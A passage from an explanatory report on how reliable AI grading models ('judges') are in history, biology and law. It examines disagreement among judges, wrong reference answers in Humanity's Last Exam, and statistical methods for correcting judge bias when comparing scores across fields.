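Ortu and colleagues turned each of their 500 events into 11 writing tasks, including a textbook chapter, a social media post and a debate, and gave them to five medium-sized models. Three judges, each with both references, decided by majority vote whether each response was factual. They judged between 10.6% and 31.6% of responses to neutral prompts not factual, depending on the model. When the prompts pushed for the revisionist account, the rates rose to between 80.7% and 96.9%.

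The individual judges often disagreed, even though they had the same references. The table shows the percentage of responses that each judge rejected for two of the models:

| Model and type of prompt | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3-235B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, neutral | 17.2 | 8.3 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, neutral | 21.2 | 11.2 | 25.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, revisionist | 71.7 | 71.6 | 89.6 |
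| Qwen3-32B, revisionist | 95.1 | 93.0 | 80.2 |

Gemma put these two models in the opposite order from the other judges with both types of prompt. With revisionist prompts, it rated GPT-4.1 mini and Grok 3 mini as the two worst models, while the other judges rated them as the two most resistant. These results conflict with the paper's suggestion that the choice of judge affects the rates but not the comparison between models.

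The judges agreed with one another on 77.7% of the verdicts on whether a response was factual. They also gave each non-factual response one of four grades, from endorsing the revisionist account to telling the truth with small flaws, and agreed on only 59.2% of those grades. Deciding whether an account softens the facts or gives both sides too much credit seems harder than deciding whether it is broadly true.

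### Why 0.56 and 0.72 are not like for like

To check the judges, Ortu and colleagues had five people grade 30 responses. They measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which uses the same formula as Cohen's kappa but estimates chance differently. If π is the average share of responses that the graders pass, then

chance = 2π(1 − π)

The AC1 agreement statistic avoids the very low values that kappa can take when nearly all answers deserve the same mark. If two graders each pass 90% of responses and agree on 90%, their kappa is 0.44 and their AC1 is 0.88.

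The five people agreed with one another at an AC1 of 0.56, and the majority vote of the three judges agreed with the majority vote of the five people at 0.72. Ortu and colleagues conclude that the judges are at least as consistent as human annotators, but the first figure compares individuals and the second compares majorities. A majority vote cancels some individual mistakes, so two majorities should agree more than two individuals even if the judges are no better than the people.

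A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. The judges' majority matched the human majority on 86.2% of responses, which gives an AC1 of 0.72 if about half the responses deserved to pass. (The percentage fits 25 of 29 responses, so one of the 30 may have dropped out.) On such a sample, an AC1 of 0.56 means that two people agreed about 78% of the time. Suppose that each response has a right verdict, that every person finds it with probability p, and that their errors are independent. Then

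p² + (1 − p)² = 0.78, so p ≈ 0.874

A majority of five such people would be correct on about 98.4% of responses. A sixth person would match that majority on 0.874 × 0.984 + 0.126 × 0.016 = 86.2% of responses, the same rate as the judges' majority. Three more people voting together would match it on about 94%, for an AC1 of 0.88. On these assumptions, the three judges together did only about as well as one additional person.

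Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because some responses are hard for everyone to grade. The sample is also tiny. With 25 matches out of 29, the true match rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 95%.

The five people were not historians but graduate students in natural language processing (the field that develops language models), although the paper calls them "human experts" at one point. No professional historians helped write the references. The check therefore shows that the judges apply the instructions much as other careful readers do, but it doesn't show that historians would agree with the verdicts.

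### Few judges face historians

Fox, Samra and Jung (2026) make the fairer comparison in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*. Two examiners marked each of 32,534 answers to mock GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. The researchers compared a model's average agreement with the two examiners to the examiners' agreement with each other. In English, GPT-5.5's agreement was 0.75 and the examiners' was 0.65, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). The five subjects did not include history.

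Few published studies measure how closely model judges agree with history specialists. Besides ProHist-Bench, the most direct evidence comes from *SAS-Bench* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which gave judges reference answers and marking guidelines for 128 history questions from China's university entrance exam. On 640 answers, agreement with subject experts was 0.81 for DeepSeek-R1 but only 0.55 for GPT-4o mini, measured by a version of QWK that also counts the marks for each step.

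Models wrote most of those answers, often by rephrasing the reference or inserting errors into it, so these answers may be easier to grade than real students' work. One group of experts marked the answers and another checked the marks, and they discussed any large differences until they agreed. The final marks therefore don't show how much the experts disagreed at first.

*Using Large Language Models for Automated Grading of Student Writing about Science* (2024) reports that GPT-4 roughly matched instructors' grades in three online courses, one of them on the history and philosophy of astronomy. But the three courses had only 12 questions in total. None of these studies compares a judge's grades with those of individual historians, and the historians' grades with one another, as Fox and colleagues did with examiners in other subjects, so we can't say with much confidence whether judges grade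 long history answers as well as historians do.

Exam data suggest that matching human examiners in history is not a very high bar. Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* reports figures from Ofqual, England's exam regulator, on how often pupils receive the "definitive" grade, which is based on senior examiners' marks. For a history paper, the probability was just over 62%. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira point out in *Marking consistency metrics*, a later report for Ofqual, that some answers may have more than one legitimate mark, although exam boards record only one. Some of the remaining 38% may therefore reflect reasonable differences of judgment, and a model judge could differ from a senior examiner about that often without being worse than an ordinary examiner.

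## Biology: references that the literature contradicts

Many biological facts hold only for certain species, conditions or definitions. This makes reference answers in biology harder to settle than one might expect, given that they usually state something people have measured or observed rather than a historian's interpretation. For example, red blood cells have no nucleus in humans but have one in chickens. How fast bacteria divide depends on temperature and food. Zoologists long counted one species of giraffe and many now count four, and the number depends partly on how they define a species.

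Published findings also change. For about 30 years, textbooks listed the human chromosome number as 48, until a paper in 1956 reported 46. A judge that followed the older reference would have marked every correct answer wrong.

A question writer can avoid many of these problems by naming the species, the conditions and the date. Avoiding them is harder on little-studied topics, where an answer may rest on one or two papers. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the Humanity's Last Exam paper, includes a sample question about how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports, which probably very few anatomists have ever checked.

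### The FutureHouse audit

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, was testing them on the exam's biology and chemistry questions when its staff noticed reference answers that looked wrong. In July 2025 it published an audit of all 321 of these questions that don't need an image. Its agent Crow, which runs on the open-source tool PaperQA2, searched for published evidence about each answer and the explanation behind it. Independent biology and chemistry experts also assessed the questions.

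FutureHouse found that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted 29% (± 3.7 points) of the answers, or about 93 questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse found support in the literature for about half of the answers, and that about a fifth depended on how one interprets the question or the evidence.

One question from the audit asks for the "beyond-use date" of a single-dose ampule, meaning how long staff may use the drug after opening the ampule in a sterile environment. The reference answer is one hour, and its author cites the standards of the United States Pharmacopeia. FutureHouse read the same standard and concluded that the one-hour limit covers vials but not ampules, which staff must use immediately. An outside expert agreed. A judge that follows the reference would mark the answer "immediately" wrong.

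FutureHouse thinks the mistake may come from an easily misread slide presentation, and it noticed that AI research tools often reach the same wrong answer from it. An automated search can therefore confirm a faulty reference as well as expose one, so there is good reason to have experts check its findings.

The second example is less clear. The question is which of five foods adult snakeflies have been recorded eating, and the reference answer is nectar. Three of the other four foods come from New Zealand, and the question's author ruled those out because nobody had ever found a snakefly there. People did introduce snakeflies to New Zealand around 1900, but the insects did not become established. FutureHouse found no good source for nectar. One study of the stomach contents of snakeflies and related insects found aphids and occasionally pollen, but no nectar.

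This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the question asks only whether anybody has recorded the behavior. One old field note would make the reference answer correct, and FutureHouse accepts that one may exist. It objects that a biologist who knew the literature would still reject the answer, although the exam's reviewers had instructions to accept only questions with one objectively correct answer.

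A reference answer can be right even when published papers contradict it, because papers also contradict each other and some are mistaken. The rules of Humanity's Last Exam also asked for questions that a search could not easily answer and allowed question writers to use unpublished research, so some of its references could be right even if everything in print contradicts them. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes the 29% as incorrect or misleading answers, which goes further than the audit's own wording.

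### The organizers' reply

Phan and colleagues, who organized the exam, replied with the review of biology, chemistry and health questions mentioned earlier. It put expert disagreement at about 18%, or 25% if one dissenter was enough to count as disagreement, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's method. They also say that 18% is in line with other difficult benchmarks, and that physicians often disagree about complex health questions.

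The rule for counting dissent can easily produce a gap of this size. Suppose that 15% of the references are wrong and three experts check each one independently. Each expert spots a wrong reference 80% of the time and mistakenly rejects a sound one 5% of the time. If one dissenter is enough, the experts flag

- 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2% of the wrong references
- 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% of the sound ones

which comes to 27% of all the questions. If two of the three must dissent, they flag 89.6% of the wrong references and only 0.7% of the sound ones, or 14% of all the questions. The first rule nearly doubles the apparent error rate, and the second slightly understates it.

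A literature search covers so many papers that it may find one that conflicts with an answer and count that as a contradiction. It can also find evidence that a few experts working from memory would miss. The organizers' reviewers could make the opposite mistake by agreeing on a textbook answer that recent work has overturned. The two audits also covered somewhat different questions, since only the organizers' audit included health.

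The share of references that are plainly wrong is probably closer to 18% than to 29%. But questions with debatable answers are also unsuitable for a judge that has only one reference. If FutureHouse's categories are roughly right, only about half of the 321 questions were safe to grade this way.

### How the filter collects errors

The exam accepted only questions that leading models failed, which favored wrong references. How strongly depends on how many of the sound questions the models could answer. Let w be the share of submitted questions with a wrong reference, and f the share of sound questions that defeat the models. If the models fail every question with a wrong reference, its share after filtering is

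w / [w + (1 − w)f]

With w at 3%, the share is 6% if the models get half of the sound questions wrong and 38% if they get only one in twenty wrong. The share rises as models get stronger, so a test built the same way against today's models would contain more faulty references unless its reviewers were much more careful.

The filter drops questions where the models share the author's misconception, because the models then give the "correct" answer. The errors that remain are mostly ones the models did not make, so they lower the scores of models that have the facts right.

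Multiple-choice questions had a separate rule that was no safer. They passed if the models did worse on average than random guessing. A random guess on a seven-option question matches the answer key 14% of the time, but a model that knows the subject never matches it when the author has marked the wrong option as correct, which helps the flawed question pass.

The organizers also gave question writers a reason to keep trying. They offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone whose question was accepted could become a co-author of the paper. This attracted experts but also rewarded trick questions. Ríos mentions one about the rarest noble gas on Earth in a particular year. The reference answer is oganesson. Laboratories have made only about five atoms of it, chemists expect it to be a solid, and some doubt that it behaves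 like a noble gas.

Expert review should have removed many of these questions, but it is hard to tell how well it worked because nobody knows what share of the original attempts had wrong references. About 13,000 of some 70,000 attempts got past the models, and 2,500 questions reached the public test. If 3% of the attempts had wrong references and 15.4% of the public questions still do, the later stages kept about 18% of the faulty questions and 19% of the sound ones, which is hardly better than chance. If 6% of the attempts had wrong references, those stages kept 9% of the faulty questions and 24% of the sound ones, so they filtered out faulty questions fairly well.

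The physics questions suggest that filtering for questions that models fail affects the rate of wrong references more than the subject does. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions, most of which require several steps of reasoning. In 16, the reference was incorrect or physically impossible. Others had more than one defensible answer. For example, the reference answer to a question about metal fatigue uses a maximum of ten million load cycles, but one million is an equally standard choice. With only 99 questions, the true rate of wrong references could be anywhere from about 10% to 25%, so physics could be as bad as biology or clearly better. Ordinary biology tests, which don't use this filter, probably have far fewer wrong references than this exam.

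### What the judge can do about it

The exam's original judge, OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini, compares the final answer with the reference and allows for differences of format, such as a decimal instead of a fraction. Its prompt instructs it not to solve the problem or argue for another answer. If the judge follows that instruction, a model that gets every fact right can score at most 82% when 18% of the references are wrong, and 71% when 29% are. A higher score would mean the model had repeated some of the errors, perhaps because it had seen the test.

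Giving judges more freedom to depart from the reference might not help much. On the science questions in SciQ, GPT-4o passed only 6.3% of the true answers that contradicted a plausible false reference. The judges that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested on this exam were wrong about 3% to 4% of the time across all subjects, by a standard that mostly assumed the references were correct. Errors in the biology references are therefore likely to cause several times as many wrong marks as errors by the judge.

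Correcting the references is more promising. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that both Crow and human experts had validated, and Zhai and colleagues later revised the whole exam. But the FutureHouse set is biased toward questions whose answers a literature agent can confirm, so agents like FutureHouse's would probably do better on it than on biology questions in general.

### Judges compared with biologists

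Grading long biology answers takes more than matching them to a short reference. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues at the research organization RAND, 2026) tested five models as judges of 48 open-ended answers. The standard for each answer was the average grade from three biologists with doctorates. The models used the biologists' rubrics, with 1 to 22 criteria per question.

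The researchers compared four ways of using a rubric:

- **Plain rubric:** the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one grade.
- **Separate criteria:** the judge marks each criterion in a separate call, and a program adds up the points.
- **Rewritten rubric:** a language model first expands the rubric with more detailed rules and examples.
- **Tuned prompt:** a program tries many versions of the prompt and keeps the one that works best on artificial answers.

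These are the average differences from the biologists' grades, as a fraction of the full scale, so 0.120 means 1.2 points on a question worth 10:

| Judge | Plain rubric | Separate criteria | Rewritten rubric | Tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.149 | 0.283 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.192 | 0.213 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.184 | 0.204 |
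| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.258 | 0.251 |

Dev and colleagues recommend the plain rubric as the default. In biology, it had the lowest error for the two larger models, although GPT-4.1 did almost as well with the tuned prompt. The three weaker models did better with separate criteria, perhaps because they are less reliable when applying many criteria at once. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance, and the statistically significant gains behind the recommendation come from other tasks. Still, rewriting the rubric or tuning the prompt made four of the five judges worse, so there is little reason to do either. The researchers suspect that the tuned prompts fitted the artificial answers too closely.

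Three research assistants who had taken at most introductory college biology graded the same answers with the same rubrics and no web search. Their average error was 0.187, compared with 0.120 for GPT-4.1, which cost less than a thousandth as much. The gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for differences between graders. That analysis seems to compare GPT-4.1 with just one of the assistants, whose error was about 0.137. If so, the other two averaged about 0.21, and someone with little training in biology can come close to GPT-4.1 with a good rubric.

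Part of the remaining error may come from disagreement among the biologists. Suppose a question has a single criterion worth one point, and two of the three biologists award it. Their average is 0.67, so a judge that must give 0 or 1 is off by at least 0.33. The study also has no fourth biologist for comparison, so it doesn't show whether an error of 0.120 is as low as an expert's would be.

The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and none is a reasoning model. The answers came from Mistral 7B, a small model whose mistakes are probably easier to spot than those of current models. Newer judges may grade better, but the errors they have to catch will also be more convincing.

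### Medical exams and newly published findings

Comparisons with specialists are easier to find in medicine and dentistry than in ordinary biology. In *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading*, three doctors graded 902 short answers by medical students in Paris, using reference answers and rubrics. They agreed with one another at a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.90, so specialists can grade short factual answers very consistently.

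The choice of judge still matters for such answers. *Calibration of AI large language models with human subject matter experts* compares two judges with three dental experts on 2,358 short answers to nine clinical questions. The intraclass correlation, another measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.87 between DeepSeek-3 and the experts, 0.64 between ChatGPT-4 and the experts, and 0.84 among the experts themselves. But on a 12-point rubric, DeepSeek-3 matched the experts' score exactly on only 43.3% of answers and was more than one point off on 37.6%, so it is less reliable for grading individual answers than 0.87 suggests.

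A newer benchmark, *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026), uses a judge to score answers about biological discoveries from 1 to 5 against a reference. Three human experts checked the judge with a replacement test that researchers have also used in law. The probability that the judge matched or beat one of the experts was above 0.8. Like the judge, the experts assessed how well answers matched the references, so the test doesn't show whether the references are right.

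That question matters here because the benchmark uses papers recently added to PubMed, a biomedical database, so that models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Recent findings are also the ones other laboratories have had the least time to repeat or refute.

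## Whether scores from different fields can be compared

Judges and references err differently in law, history and biology, so equal scores may not mean equal accuracy. If evaluators know a judge's sensitivity and specificity in each field, they can calculate how much of a gap in scores comes from the judge and correct for it. The calculation is simple, but it is difficult to measure both rates for every field.

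### How a judge creates a gap

Let a be a model's true accuracy in a field, q1 the judge's sensitivity and q0 its specificity. The measured score p adds up the correct and the wrong answers that the judge passes:

p = a × q1 + (1 − a)(1 − q0)

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% in both law and history. In law, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.97, like the strict fire-safety judge in *Beyond Case Law*. In history, we'll assume 0.97 and 0.95. The scores are

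- law: 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.03 = 60.4%
- history: 0.70 × 0.97 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 69.4%

The entire 9-point gap comes from the judge. The model would need a true accuracy of 81% in law to score 69.4% there too.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends solving the equation for a, a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

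a = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

This gives 0.574 / 0.82 = 70% in law and 0.644 / 0.92 = 70% in history. The formula works only if the judge does better than chance, meaning that q0 + q1 is more than 1. If the sum is only slightly more than 1, the small denominator magnifies any error in the other numbers.

### Why rankings are safer than levels

The first equation gives a score of 3% plus 0.82 times the true accuracy in law, and 5% plus 0.92 times the true accuracy in history. If the judge has the same error rates for every model, the more accurate of two models in a field always has the higher expected score, but a true lead of 10 points shrinks to 8.2 in law and 9.2 in history.

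Comparing models by their average over several fields is less safe. Suppose one model is right on 80% of the law questions and 60% of the history questions, and another is right on 60% of the law questions and 80% of the history questions. Both average 70%, but the judge's scores average 64.4% for the first model and 65.4% for the second. The second scores a point higher because it is stronger in history, where the judge is better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

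Even the ranking within one field can be wrong if the judge is stricter with some models than others. Suppose the true accuracies in law are 72% and 70%, but the judge passes 85% of the first model's correct answers and 89% of the second's, perhaps because the second model writes more like the reference. The scores are then 62.0% and 63.2%, so the less accurate model ranks higher. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a similar problem with corrected scores. It treats comparisons between models as more fragile than a single model's score, because one correction may not suit all models equally well.

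### The cost of a small labelled sample

To estimate q0 and q1, evaluators need answers that people have marked as well as the judge. Let n be the number of test answers, and let m1 and m0 be the numbers of correct and wrong answers in the labelled sample. The standard error of the corrected accuracy is approximately

√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)²q0(1 − q0)/m0 + a²q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)

The first term comes from the limited number of test questions and the other two from the limited number of human marks. In the example, suppose each field has 1,000 test answers and a separate labelled sample of 100, of which 70 are correct. The approximate 95% margins of error are:

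| | Law | History |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected score | 60.4% ± 3.0 | 69.4% ± 2.9 |
| Corrected score | 70% ± 8.3 | 70% ± 5.0 |
| The 100 human marks alone | 70% ± 9.0 | 70% ± 9.0 |

In law, the correction removes a large bias, but the result is hardly more precise than the human marks alone. In history, the correction does more harm than good, because the uncorrected score was only 0.6 points off. The corrected gap between the fields has a margin of error of 9.7 points, slightly more than the false gap that the correction removed. With 1,000 labelled answers per field, that margin would fall to about 5.5 points, most of it from the limited number of test questions.

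Corrections on real data can be just as imprecise. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tests the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' responses. The corrected win rates were close to the true ones on average, but the 95% intervals for six models were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the judges tested there was accurate enough for the correction to beat using the human votes alone, though GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

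A small check that finds no errors can also be misleading. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) tested AI assistants on the EU AI Act, and a human reviewer agreed with the judge in all 50 sampled cases. If the true rate of disagreement were 5.8%, a sample of 50 would contain no disagreements about one time in twenty. If the judge was too strict in all of those disagreements, the score could be almost 6 points too low.

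### Whether error rates carry over to other datasets

A judge's error rates measured in one field may not be suitable for correcting scores in another, although reusing them would save evaluators a lot of work. The correction allows the labelled sample and the test to contain different shares of correct answers, but it requires the judge to have the same sensitivity and specificity on both. Correcting the law score with the history judge's rates would give 60.2%, no better than the uncorrected score, and correcting the history score with the law judge's rates would give 81%.

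Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five judges on 14 datasets that people had labelled. The judges decided whether a source document supported a claim, so they had no reference answers. These are the error rates of two judges with nearly the same average accuracy, GPT-4 Turbo and the small specialized model Bespoke-7B, on four of the datasets:

| Claims from | Supported claims rejected, GPT-4 Turbo | Unsupported claims accepted, GPT-4 Turbo | Supported claims rejected, Bespoke-7B | Unsupported claims accepted, Bespoke-7B |
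|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (AggreFact-CNN) | 2.2% | 71.2% | 6.0% | 69.5% |
| Texts based on Yelp data (RAGTruth-Yelp) | 7.4% | 23.1% | 19.2% | 17.6% |
| ChatGPT responses (FactCheck-GPT) | 25.6% | 14.5% | 35.3% | 9.3% |
| Long answers (ExpertQA) | 31.5% | 46.9% | 46.8% | 33.2% |

With these error rates, GPT-4 Turbo would score a system that is right 70% of the time at 90% on the news summaries and 56% on the ChatGPT responses. Some of the variation may come from errors in the human labels, which the study assumes are accurate. References would probably lower the error rates and make them more alike, and the judges are old models. But the result is a good reason not to assume that one pair of error rates fits every field.

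### Whether they carry over to other models

Godbole and Jia also estimated Bespoke-7B's error rates on one system's output, then used those rates in the formula above to correct the scores of five other systems on the same task. The correction made the scores less accurate on three of four datasets. For one set of news summaries, the average error rose from 3.9 to 15.3 points. On the fourth dataset, it fell from 14.4 to 7.2 points.

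The correction did worst when the judge's error rates were estimated on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the system with the fewest unsupported claims. It increased the error on all four datasets, in one case from 4.5 to 65.6 points. Godbole and Jia attribute this to having too few unsupported claims to estimate accurately how often the judge accepts them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the judge's true error rates differed between systems, though it does show that the best model is a poor choice for the labelled sample.

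There is more direct evidence that such differences exist. On one set of news texts, GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a judge, overstated the lowest error rate among the small systems by 7.3 points and the lowest among the large systems by 0.8. The judges also tended to accept unsupported claims that reused the document's wording and to reject supported claims that paraphrased it, so a model's writing style could affect its score. In law, the judge that Nagl and colleagues tested agreed less closely with reviewers on model-written solutions than on human-written ones.

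Rankings were more reliable. Godbole and Jia found that when people had judged one system significantly better than another, no judge model found the other significantly better. The models did, however, often miss real differences between two systems or report differences that weren't there.

Bespoke-7B produces a score, so the researchers instead adjusted its pass threshold until its total number of passes matched the human total on the labelled system. This reduced the average error on all four datasets, to between 1.9 and 6.0 points. A judge that only answers "correct" or "incorrect" has no threshold to adjust.

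Another option is to divide the answers into groups, such as short and long ones, and correct each group's score separately. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests this as an extension, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also lets error rates vary between groups. But each group needs its own sample of labelled answers, so six fields with two groups each would need twelve samples.

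*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) takes a more cautious approach to agents, whose work a judge reads as a record of many steps. It proposes correcting a score only if the labelled sample covers the kind of record being tested, and otherwise reporting a range of possible scores. The researchers have not yet tested this on real agent evaluations with live judges. Still, a range would also be better for a field where nobody has checked the judge's grading, because a single corrected score would suggest too much certainty.

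### Hard questions and answers that are hard to grade

Error rates could also differ because some fields have harder questions, though a question that is hard to answer can be easy to grade. Comparing two whole numbers, for example, takes no more skill when the problem behind them is difficult. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a test based on South Korea's college entrance exam, GPT-5 compared models' answers with the answer key. On questions with whole-number answers, it agreed with a simple program in 99.31% of 70,431 runs. It was more lenient than the program in 351 runs and stricter in 132. The program couldn't find a final answer in about a quarter of the runs, and those may have been harder to grade.

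*Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) found that model graders often marked partly correct answers as fully correct when those answers were hard to grade. The paper divides student answers from two collections into five groups, from easiest to hardest to grade, and the graders' accuracy fell steadily from the first group to the last. Some of this decline is built into the method, which infers an answer's difficulty from how many graders get it wrong. But the decline was steeper for some graders than for others.

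The same judge with the same prompt can have a different error rate in a field with many incomplete answers than in one where most answers are dates and numbers. This difference probably matters more for comparing fields than how hard the questions are to answer.

### AA-Omniscience and its six fields

AA-Omniscience is one of the few tests that cover law, the humanities and science with the same grading method. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built the original version at the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis and describe it in *AA-Omniscience*. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy. The questions call for short, exact answers, such as the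 name of the county that contained the farm in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 decision of the Arkansas Supreme Court.

The judge receives the reference answer and chooses among four labels. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, the reference is 24.8 million Btu per ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

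Every field is graded with the same prompt, but some of its rules affect certain fields more than others. Ordinary numbers have some leeway, while section and version numbers must match exactly. An answer of "25" is partially correct when the reference is "24.8", but "1.5" is incorrect when the reference is version "1.5.0". Law and software questions ask for section and version numbers more often than questions in most other fields. Some of the prompt's examples are also hard to reconcile. "100.2 million" is correct for "100 million", but "28.1 million" is only partially correct for "28 million" because it gives more detail than the reference.

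Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge because it agreed with human grading better than three other models did. They don't report how often it agreed, overall or by field. The scores of a sample of models hardly changed over ten runs, but this is little evidence of whether the judge is stricter in one field than another.

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) made GPT-5.6 Luna the judge, again citing strong agreement with people without giving figures. After that update, most models' scores on the company's overall index changed by less than a point. But the index combines several tests, and the update changed more than one of them, so the effect on AA-Omniscience, or on its law or humanities questions, could have been larger.

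The current version, 1.1, dates from October 2026 and, according to Artificial Analysis, has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy or that it had already published, added new ones, and revised others that were ambiguous or had errors. Scores from this version are not directly comparable with those from the original. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. In the original 2025 results, the highest accuracy was 39% and the highest net score was 4.8.

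### How a penalty doubles the judge's errors

The net score, originally called the Omniscience Index, subtracts incorrect answers from correct ones. With c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and n not attempted,

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + n)

The penalty discourages guessing because a wrong answer scores lower than an admission of not knowing. But it also doubles the effect of a grading error on the score. A correct answer marked incorrect loses the point it earned and a second point as a penalty, while an incorrect answer marked correct adds two points instead of one.

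In the law and history example, suppose the model attempts every question and the judge uses only "correct" and "incorrect". The true net score is 70 − 30 = 40 in both fields. The measured scores are 60.4 − 39.6 = 20.8 in law and 69.4 − 30.6 = 38.8 in history. Subtracting the incorrect answers doubles the false gap between the fields from 9 points to 18.

A few grading errors can noticeably change the leading model's scores. It had 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, so the judge must have marked about 12% of its answers incorrect and about 9% partial or not attempted. If the judge was wrong about 3 of those 12 percentage points, and those answers were correct, the true accuracy would be 82% and the true net score 73. The hallucination rate, which is the share of incorrect answers among all those not marked correct, would fall from 12/21, or 57%, to 9/18, or 50%. Better models have fewer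 answers not marked correct, so each grading error changes their hallucination rate more.

Correcting a net score also takes more labelled answers. With four labels, evaluators have to estimate how often the judge gives each label to each true type of answer. That makes 12 independent rates per field instead of two, for a total of 72 across six fields.

Artificial Analysis avoids some of these problems by coloring each field's results on its own scale, from the lowest-scoring model to the highest. The chart therefore shows which models do best in law, but not whether models do better in law than in health. Comparisons between models within a field are sound if the judge treats all the models alike. In the 2025 version, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

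### Separating knowledge, difficulty and grading error

A gap between scores in two fields can come from differences in the tested model's knowledge, the difficulty of the questions, or grading error, which includes both faulty references and the judge's mistakes. Human grades can help separate all of the grading error from the other two causes only if the graders check the facts instead of relying on the references.

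The difficulty of the questions is harder to separate from a model's knowledge, because test makers choose the questions. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly in each of two fields. The test makers then remove the questions that every model gets right, 300 in the first field and 100 in the second. The model's score is now 500/700 (71%) in the first field and 700/900 (78%) in the second, although its knowledge has not changed. AA-Omniscience removes easy questions in this way, so part of any gap between its scores in different fields could come from the filter.

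HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 78% on reasoning, but on knowledge Claude scores 58% and GPT-6 Astra scores 50%. The judge is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap between reasoning and knowledge. To lower a true 78% to 58%, it would have to mark about a quarter of the correct knowledge answers wrong, far more than good judges usually do on short answers with references. Faulty references might explain more of the gap. But we can't tell from the scores whether the models are worse at recalling facts than at reasoning, or whether the makers chose harder knowledge questions. The scores are more informative for comparing the two models, which tie on reasoning, while Claude leads by 8 points on knowledge.

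Human scores on the same questions give an independent measure of difficulty. *KCSAT-ML* includes official error rates for the students who took the exam, and Gao and colleagues had historians take their history test. To compare law and history, evaluators could ask specialists in each field to answer the same questions as the model.

For example, suppose a model scores 60% in law and 76% in history, and the judges have the error rates from the earlier example. The corrected scores are 69.5% and 77.2%, so grading error accounts for about half of the 16-point gap. Suppose also that lawyers answer 75% of the law questions correctly and historians answer 83% of the history questions correctly. The model is then 5.5 points behind the lawyers and 5.8 behind the historians, so there is no sign that it knows less law than history. This comparison assumes that the lawyers are as good at law as the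 historians are at history, which no test score can establish. And if each labelled sample had only 100 answers, the margin of error would be larger than the remaining 7.7-point gap.
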